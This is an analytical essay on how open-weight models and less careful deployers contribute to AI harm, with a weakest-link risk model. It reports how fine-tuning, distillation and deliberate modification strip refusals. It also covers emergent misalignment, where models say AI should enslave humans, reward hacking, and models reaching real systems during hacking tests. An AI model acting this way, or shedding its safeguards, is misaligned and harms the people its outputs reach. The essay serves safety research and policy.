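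The choice of tests probably explains part of this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different periods shouldn't be compared on one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leading models have almost mastered a test, it can't measure their further progress, and the models behind them appear to catch up. This may have happened with the test of finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one percentage point of each other.

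It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. AISI did not assume that open models would quickly match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, but by September GLM-5.3 had come close. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as strong, like Mythos Preview, at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview support their description fairly well.

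All these measurements start from a public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the open-weight models may be further behind the leaders' internal models. The second premise still holds for general ability and hacking, since every estimate is well under a year. AISI warns against extending its result to other subjects, and none of these measurements specifically covers help with biological weapons, where a longer lag would matter a great deal.

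### Attacks that use open-weight models

A short lag gives laggards the means to do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm they do. For example, the developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before users receive the update, and anyone can study a fix to work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. In the attack that *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer. But Lambert adds that a criminal would still have to set up such a page, and that finding the flaw is one step among several.

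Lambert argued in October that open-weight models were doing less damage than many people had predicted. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Disclosures of critical software flaws then surged, in what was called "Black October", and reports of hacks increased too. By the end of the month Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The disclosures are poor evidence of harm by themselves, because people often disclose a flaw to get it fixed.

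Better evidence came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the increase ran across sectors. The attackers used software frameworks that security testers had originally developed to check defences, and that let a model carry out an attack largely by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

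So open-weight models play a part, but Martin doesn't say how many attacks used them or how many used resold access. The resellers sell access to hosted models, some of which may belong to the leading developers. The date fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which were public by early September, but the attackers' frameworks could also have caused the rise with older models.

Individual cases leave the same uncertainty about whose models attackers use. Artex, the framework that the NCSC singled out, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Martin doesn't identify the model in either case. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An open-source agent can run on a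 closed model, so the finding doesn't show whose model the attackers used.

Stronger attackers also haven't yet caused as much harm as the number of newly found flaws might suggest. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, but experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By 1 December, some security companies were turning customers away because of a rise in attacks that they blamed on AI, although not all companies agreed, according to *Security companies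 are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026).

Much of the harm could also be avoided without changing the models. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI helps attackers find an exposed password or an unprotected connection faster and more cheaply. The organisations most at risk are therefore those with poor security, whether or not they use AI themselves.

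Open-weight models have helped defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. A full account of the harm would have to subtract the attacks this work prevents, which are even harder to count than those that happen.

### Harm that starts with the leaders' models

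Attackers also use the leaders' hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

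Other users appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and gained access to airline systems with tens of millions of passenger records. They also stole other companies' API keys, the passwords software uses to connect to a hosted model, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack more organisations.

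Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. But they show that serious harm doesn't require the newest models, since the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards against it. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so attackers could probably carry out many of these operations with downloaded weights, where no developer could interrupt them.

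The leaders' models have also caused harm that nobody intended. In the AISI hacking test described above, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project in July 2026. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials.

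The organisations running these tests had a great deal of safety capacity, so expertise doesn't prevent every accident. But a hacking test encourages dangerous behaviour, so the incidents don't show that the model would do the same as often in ordinary tasks. Even Anthropic missed one of its own cases in its first search, so a laggard such as a five-person software company might never find out that its agent had got into somebody else's server.

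### Failures at small deployers

Cybersecurity agencies and threat teams count attacks, so their figures omit failures with no attacker, such as the clinic's assistant underrating urgent messages. That kind of failure triggers no alert. The patient who waits too long may not know that software sorted the messages, and a receptionist who notices one mistake can easily take it for bad luck. If the clinic does discover a pattern, it has little reason to publish it. The software shop with the live database would notice that the data was gone, but it would probably tell only its customer.

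Each of these deployers could do little harm, yet there are so many that the total could be large. The total could also be small, because many of them use AI for tasks where a person checks the result. Neither the attack reports nor the capability tests help determine which is true. For deployers who lack ability and mean no harm, the fourth premise therefore depends on a plausible account of how things go wrong, with very little measurement to support it.

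### What is known about the shares

A criminal who uses Claude to break into an airline is a laggard deployer, because he has no will to use the model safely, but the model comes from a leader. Nearly all deliberate misuse comes from laggards, more or less by definition, if it is classified by the user's conduct, but all the cases in Anthropic's report come from a leader if they are classified by the model's origin. A more useful distinction for the argument is whether the developer could have stepped in. Anthropic could close the accounts of the people it caught, but nobody can cut off a person who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine.

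Even on that count, no source gives a percentage. Uneven evidence also makes the leaders look worse, because Anthropic can search its customers' conversations and publish what it finds, but no comparable record exists for downloaded models. A lack of documented cases involving downloaded models is therefore weak evidence that there are few.

Any future estimate of the share of AI-assisted attacks that involve open-weight models would also need to be compared with those models' share of ordinary use. If the estimate were half, that might simply reflect how much people use them for everything. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The dates differ and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT, but open-weight models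 clearly account for a great deal of the world's AI use.

The source of harm is fairly clear only for synthetic child sexual abuse images, where modified open-weight models are the most common tools. Open-weight and hosted models both contribute substantially to hacking, but in unknown proportions. Most well-documented cases of accidents come from leading developers and expert testers, who are also the ones who look for them.

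Past incidents are an even weaker guide to the worst outcomes. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) treat such an attack as still to come and make nine predictions about how it may happen. The fourth premise concerns the harm that laggards can do, and a single attack of that kind could do more harm than every incident so far. The evidence from hacking is reason to take the laggards' share of the harm seriously, but it doesn't show that their share is the larger one. Investigators could reduce the uncertainty by recording which model an attacker used and whether it ran on a developer's servers or the attacker's own.

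## How safety is lost when a model is adapted

The argument's third premise is that safeguards do not travel with capabilities. This is true of system-level safeguards, which are not included when somebody downloads the weights. Trained refusals are included, so the premise holds for them only if later changes to the model weaken or remove them.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Safety training removes little of what a model learned about fraud, poisons and malicious software during pre-training. It mainly teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The examples that a law firm or a software company later uses for fine-tuning are meant to show good answers, so they rarely include refusals. Each example shifts the weights slightly towards answering, and little or nothing in the data trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

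Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 for one pass on public collections of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 5 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and more than 30 per cent afterwards. For Llama 2, the share rose from under 1 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's hosted service, so the problem also affected models whose weights were not public.

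Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use Qi and colleagues' test of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran it on two newer open-weight models after fine-tuning them on Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered.

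| Model | What the fine-tuning changed | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA additions only | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA additions only | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Additional refusal training of the ordinary kind, which is not designed to survive modification, did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues first trained versions of both models on 10,000 more examples of refusals, until they answered none of the harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the Llama version answered 60 per cent of the harmful requests and the Qwen version answered 68 per cent.

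Guo and colleagues compared a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate after each layer whether it is heading towards refusing or answering. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but left the ability to recognise one largely intact.

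They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request, the gradient *g* lists how fast the logarithm of the probability of a refusal changes with each weight. The sharpness of one part of the model is the largest average of (*g* · *v*)² across requests for any direction *v* of length one. It measures how strongly refusals react to a small step in the most sensitive direction. Before this fine-tuning, the most sensitive directions accounted for about half of the measured sensitivity of refusals, against about a quarter for answers to a science quiz, so refusals depended on fewer directions. After 100 harmless examples, sharpness in a part of the last layer grew 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for the quiz. Since this increase appears after the fine-tuning, it describes the damage better than it explains how the damage began.

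A competing explanation is that a few harmless examples push the weights directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 examples that pushed against it least. The fine-tuned Llama model still answered 53 or 67 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the selection method, compared with 76 per cent with random examples. Choosing data carefully reduces the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it.

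The damage is easy to repair. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. A firm that lacks expertise could manage this, but only if it knew the model needed repair.

### How often it happens and when safety survives

The most alarming figures come from training all the weights, which also damaged the Llama model in other ways. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69 to 55 per cent, so a firm that tested general ability would probably have noticed and rejected it. But Qwen's score fell only from 74 to 70 per cent, and a firm could easily have accepted that model even though it answered nearly two thirds of the harmful requests.

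Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected the settings of 49,982 models on Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned with lightweight methods, and found that 48,007 used LoRA. They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion weights with LoRA and three other lightweight methods, using about 20,000 conversations at a time. On a scale where 100 means that every answer to a harmful request is safe, the four original models averaged 81. The 235 fine-tuned models that still worked properly scored an average of 2.6 points lower than their originals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

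LoRA mostly preserved safety in this experiment, while two methods that train an invisible addition to the user's prompt tended to lower it. Among the starting models, only Google's Gemma became significantly less safe on average, and Qwen improved slightly. These averages hide differences by subject, as the models became less safe on child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy, but safer on malicious software.

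Other experiments found larger losses with ordinary data. Across five model families and four tasks, *SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32 to 40 per cent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics, so LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to act as agents that use websites and write code, and the models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Such a loss matters more in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent takes actions.

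All these researchers fine-tuned their own models, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran 15 public tests on models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points out of 100 lower on safety than Meta's official version. One of the eight was Meta's raw model from before it learned to follow instructions, and without it the average loss is about 3 points. Four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B showed no average loss of safety. General ability fell by more than 9 points in both groups, so the modifications generally damaged usefulness more than safety. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some models that their makers had meant to be unsafe, and they favored well-documented models, so their figures don't give the rate of accidental loss among all published models.

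The spread is more useful to a deployer than the averages. Among the Llama derivatives, one lost 14 points of safety and another gained 6. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety test of the original model doesn't carry over to its derivatives. Han and Takahashi's results support this, at least for any single derivative. One Qwen derivative gained 18 points on safety but did 30 points worse on tests of whether a model answers harmless requests, so a firm that looked only at the safety score would have missed the decline.

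A medical model's measured safety can depend heavily on the choice of test. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 8B called UltraMedical scored 61.2 on a measure of unsafe answers, against 1.6 for the original. Another medical version of the same model scored only 4.8. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while three other medical models were less safe. The two papers used different tests and may not have tested the same version of UltraMedical. A clinic could not tell from either result how the model would behave when sorting its patients' messages.

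Some of the disagreement between studies also comes from chance and from how responses are judged. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares 150 versions of two models. Versions trained on the same data with the same settings could score differently because of randomness in training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, which automated judges can't rate reliably. Their conclusions about lost safety changed with the test and the judge.

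So refusals often survive light fine-tuning on ordinary data, especially if the original model was well trained for safety. They are less likely to survive when the modifier retrains all the weights, and the results for Llama show that the amount of data can matter even with LoRA. Nobody has established how well this holds for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many weights as the larger of the two models that Guo and colleagues tested. A modifier who wants to know whether the refusals remain needs a separate test, preferably one that reports results for each kind of harm.

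### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly even when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. It praised dictators, recommended dangerous activities and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The term **emergent misalignment** refers to this spread from a narrow fault in the training data to broadly bad behaviour. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50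 per cent.

Betley and colleagues made two comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a class about security. The change therefore depended on examples in which an assistant appeared to harm an unsuspecting user, not on the flaws alone.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The model trained on flawed code still refused many harmful requests, and refused them more often than a model trained to comply with them. A deployer who tested only for refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

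Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters in the pre-training data. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The model has probably already learned in pre-training what such characters are like, so fine-tuning that makes one of their habits more probable makes the others more probable too.

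The remedies take fairly little work. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prevented much of the effect by adding to the flawed examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The instruction is left out when people later use the model. As with the security class in the original experiment, the examples no longer show an assistant that does harm unasked.

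No one knows how often this happens by accident. The researchers used data that was bad throughout, whereas a company's records usually contain a minority of mistakes. But a firm that trains a health assistant on years of unchecked advice from an internet forum might come close to the researchers' conditions, and it would have little reason to test the assistant on questions unrelated to health. Leading developers' models are also vulnerable. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread when a model learned to cheat on programming tests.

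### Distillation, compression and leaving a hosted service

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights, so safeguards built into the model can be lost. What the new model learns depends on which questions its developer asked the old one. A developer who wants to copy programming skill will ask for programs, and the answers will contain few refusals for the new model to learn from. Distillation also doesn't copy the filters and monitoring around the original service.

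In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons.

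Many of those who replied accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since it had trained its own models on other people's books and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek was too small to have made much difference to its models. Neither objection affects the warning about safeguards, but that warning is weaker than it may seem. The original safeguards don't come with the copied abilities, but a company that distils a model can do its own safety training if it has the skill and wants to. Moonshot later took some care to limit the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro.

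Compression usually does less damage. To run a large model on a modest computer, people often store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or delete the weights that seem to matter least (pruning). *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared several models before and after both treatments. Storing each weight in 4 bits left the models about as trustworthy as before, but using 3 bits or deleting half of the weights made them noticeably worse. A small deployer who downloads a moderately compressed copy therefore probably gets most of the original's refusals, although these tests cover only models from 2024 and earlier.

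A deployer can lose protection even when the model's weights don't change. If a hospital moves from a model's hosted service to a downloaded copy, the model's refusals stay the same, but the developer's system-level safeguards are gone. The hospital would have to replace them itself, and it might not know that it needed to if it had never seen them working.

How much the missing layer matters depends on how strong the refusals are by themselves. Fasano and colleagues, who are researchers at Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 in most of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Part of this gap may come from system-level safeguards, but the comparison is still relevant to an organisation choosing between the two forms of access.

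### Models published without safeguards

Some modifiers remove safeguards on purpose and publish the result. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk given in November 2025, put the number of models on Hugging Face with labels advertising a lack of safeguards at about 7,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put it at more than 6,500 in July 2026. The two counts may use different labels, so they don't show that the number has fallen. Either figure is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 835,000 models of all kinds that Taraghi and colleagues found on the site.

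Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. The rule is hard to apply because a model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily designed for crime. Deciding what duties a hosting site should have is partly a legal question.

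People who make such models say the models have honest uses. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model "into an answering machine". The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that this developer attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals find the models useful for investigating flaws. Hugging Face had trouble with the safeguards on US models after it was broken into, which supports his point. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, especially since nobody can control a model after its release.

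Woodward also notes that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, so ready-made models matter most for would-be attackers who lack the skill or patience to do that. Nobody can work out how many such people there are from the number of models, because one popular model may have a hundred thousand users while a thousand others have almost none, and several entries may be copies of one model in different sizes. The counts also miss private copies and any model whose label doesn't indicate that its safeguards were removed.

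A label also doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous than its original. Han and Takahashi's audit included a Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. It scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than Meta's official model, a smaller drop than that of a version tuned for programming.

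## Does overall safety depend on the least careful actor?

Nobody has measured what share of the total harm laggards could cause, so the fourth premise remains uncertain. Theory can help show how dangerous laggards would have to be for the premise to hold, but it can't supply the missing figure.

The argument people often give for the premise, that one careless actor is enough to cause a disaster however careful everyone else is, holds for only some dangers. Whether it holds depends on how separate people's efforts combine.

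### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways individual efforts can combine to produce a shared good such as security. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the walls of a city. The city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts if a single wall's strength depends on all the work put into it (**total effort**), on the smallest effort if attackers climb over at the lowest point (**weakest link**), and on the largest effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters (**best shot**).

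Varian then works out who makes the effort when each person decides selfishly. Two people choose efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂. The combined effort *F* is their sum (total effort), their minimum (weakest link) or their maximum (best shot), and the system works with probability *P*(*F*). Person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if it works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Under total effort and best shot, the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, *v*/*c*, does all the work. Under weakest link, neither person gains by working harder than the other, so both stop at or below the level that suits the person with the lower ratio.

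As an invented example, suppose that effort *F* makes the system work with probability *P*(*F*) = 1 − e^(−*F*). A person who relies on their own effort stops adding to it when this probability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *v* is the value they place on safety and *c* is its unit cost to them. A leading developer that values safety at 100 times its unit cost would stop at 99 per cent, and a small firm that values it at twice its own unit cost would stop at 50 per cent. Under best shot or total effort, the system is 99 per cent reliable and the small firm contributes nothing. Under weakest link, it is at most 50 per cent reliable. Tools that cut the small firm's unit cost to a tenth would raise that maximum to 95 per cent, while the same help for the leader would change nothing.

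A laggard who lacks ability has a high *c*, because safety work is difficult without experts, while one who lacks will has a low *v*. Free tools and advice lower *c*, but they don't help with a criminal, who gains when the system fails.

Hirshleifer's theory supports a fairly optimistic view of weakest-link problems, because it predicts that people contribute more when they can't rely on others to make up for them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. In their experiments, free riding (benefiting from others' efforts without contributing) was least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. But the theory is about people who all want the shared good, so it gives little reassurance about those who want to do harm.

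The number of people involved also matters. Varian finds that if people value reliability equally but differ in how hard they find the work, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include somebody who finds the work easy. But it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include somebody who finds it very hard. The spread of capable models to thousands of new deployers could therefore reduce dangers where safety depends on total effort and increase those where it depends on the weakest link.

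### Which AI dangers follow which pattern

A released pathogen is close to a weakest-link problem. One release is enough, and a refusal from a leading developer's model protects no one if the person gets the same help from another model. But only people who could make and release a pathogen pose this risk, so a clinic that uses AI to sort messages doesn't add to it, however careless the clinic is.

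Finding a reliable method of preventing misalignment is a best-shot problem, because once one team has found and published it, nobody else has to. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that one developer's use of such knowledge leaves no less of it for others. They also give two reasons why there may be too little of it. A company pays the whole cost of safety research but receives only part of the benefit, and safety methods can be so closely tied to capabilities that countries prefer to keep them secret. Even a published method reduces the risk only from developers who use it, so adoption is not a best-shot problem.

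The total harm from ordinary fraud is a sum: each criminal who uses AI to write convincing messages adds some victims, and no single criminal determines the total. If leading developers block half of the fraud that runs through their services, and the criminals don't switch to other models, they prevent that half. Less careful deployers' share of the harm is the same as their share of the fraud attempted with AI.

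Many dangers combine these patterns. One skilled team can find a flaw in widely used software and write a fix for everyone, but each organisation has to install it, and an attacker may need only one unpatched computer to get into a network. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for catastrophes that many actors could each cause alone.

### A numerical example

Suppose that actor *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year and that the actors' failures are independent. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

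*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Multiplying together each actor's chance of operating safely for the year gives the chance that all of them do. Engineers use the same rule, known as Lusser's law, for a system that fails when any of its parts fails. APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities* explains that such a system is less reliable than its least reliable part, because every additional imperfect part lowers the product.

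The table applies the formula to five leaders and 5,000 laggards. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

| Assumption | Yearly risk from each leader | Yearly risk from each laggard | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 0.01% | 39.7% |
| Leaders become perfectly safe | 0 | 0.01% | 39.3% |
| Defences cut every risk by 90 per cent | 0.01% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
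| Catastrophe requires frontier ability | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| As above, with perfectly safe leaders | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

At the example's starting point, perfect safety at all five leading developers would hardly change the total risk. The laggards account for almost all of it because there are a thousand times as many of them, even though each leader is ten times as dangerous as each laggard.

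With a thousand laggards for every leader, the laggards as a group are the larger danger whenever each of them is more than a thousandth as likely as a leader to cause a catastrophe. In the example, that threshold is 0.0001 per cent a year. If each laggard's risk is exactly at that threshold, leaders contribute half the total risk, and making the leaders safe would halve the total. The result therefore depends mainly on whether each laggard's risk is nearer to 0.01 or 0.0001 per cent a year, and no test or incident record can measure such small probabilities for an event that has not yet happened.

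The starting figures are probably far too high for the models people have used so far. A risk of 39.7 per cent a year makes at least one catastrophe more likely than not within two years.

The total also doesn't show whether the risk comes from many careless deployers or a few malicious people. If the 5,000 laggards were replaced with 50 malicious people who each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 39.8 per cent, almost the same as before. A filter that is on by default might remove most of the risk from thousands of careless deployers, but the 50 malicious people would switch it off.

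### When thousands of laggards share a few base models

The formula assumes independence, but less careful deployers rarely build their own models. Thousands may run copies or fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so a flaw in one base model can appear in many products at once. Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that only six of the papers linking the two fields dealt with the collective safety of many systems. It cites the concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities and fail in the same ways.

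Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the base models share a hidden flaw in a given year. If they do, each of the 5,000 laggards has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they don't, the laggards cause none. Each laggard's average risk is still 0.01 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe, including the leaders' contribution, falls from 39.7 to 10.4 per cent. In years with the flaw, a catastrophe is almost certain, and an average of five laggards would each cause one.

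Correlation thus makes catastrophe rarer for a given average risk, but it can make a bad year much worse. This also matters for smaller harms. If a thousand clinics use assistants built on one model, all of them may underrate messages from the same kinds of patients in the same month. But one repair can also help all of them. If the developers of the base models cut the chance of a common flaw from 10 to 1 per cent, the total risk in the example drops to about 1.5 per cent with no effort from the less careful deployers, provided that everyone with a copy uses the corrected version.

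Malicious use is less likely to follow this pattern, since criminals decide separately whom to attack. But the risks they pose can still rise together when somebody publishes a capable model with its refusals removed.

### What a careful developer should do about careless ones

The analysis so far leaves out how the actors respond to one another. A leading developer that slows down to make a model safer has to consider who might overtake it.

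Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, calls this the **deployment problem**. He assumes that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive this century, that it might develop dangerous aims, and that its developers might not be able to tell. A careful company close to building such a system may cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, or let a less careful company cause one if it moves too slowly. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield where one mine could kill every runner.

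A careful developer must therefore do more than make its own models safe. Careful companies and governments must together be able to stop less careful developers from deploying dangerous systems, or prevent those systems from causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky suggests demonstrating the dangers publicly, making agreements to avoid races, sharing safety insights while guarding model weights, having governments watch for dangerous projects, and using safe AI for defence. He expects commercial incentives to provide too little of this. Even if safety added only 10 per cent to the effort of building a powerful system, some of the many developers might not bother.

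Any company can easily use this argument to excuse the behaviour it is meant to discourage, by telling itself that its rivals are less careful and that it must therefore hurry. Karnofsky recognises this bias but has no reliable way to remove it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to hurry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

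The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, in the two-team case reduces the risk to zero.

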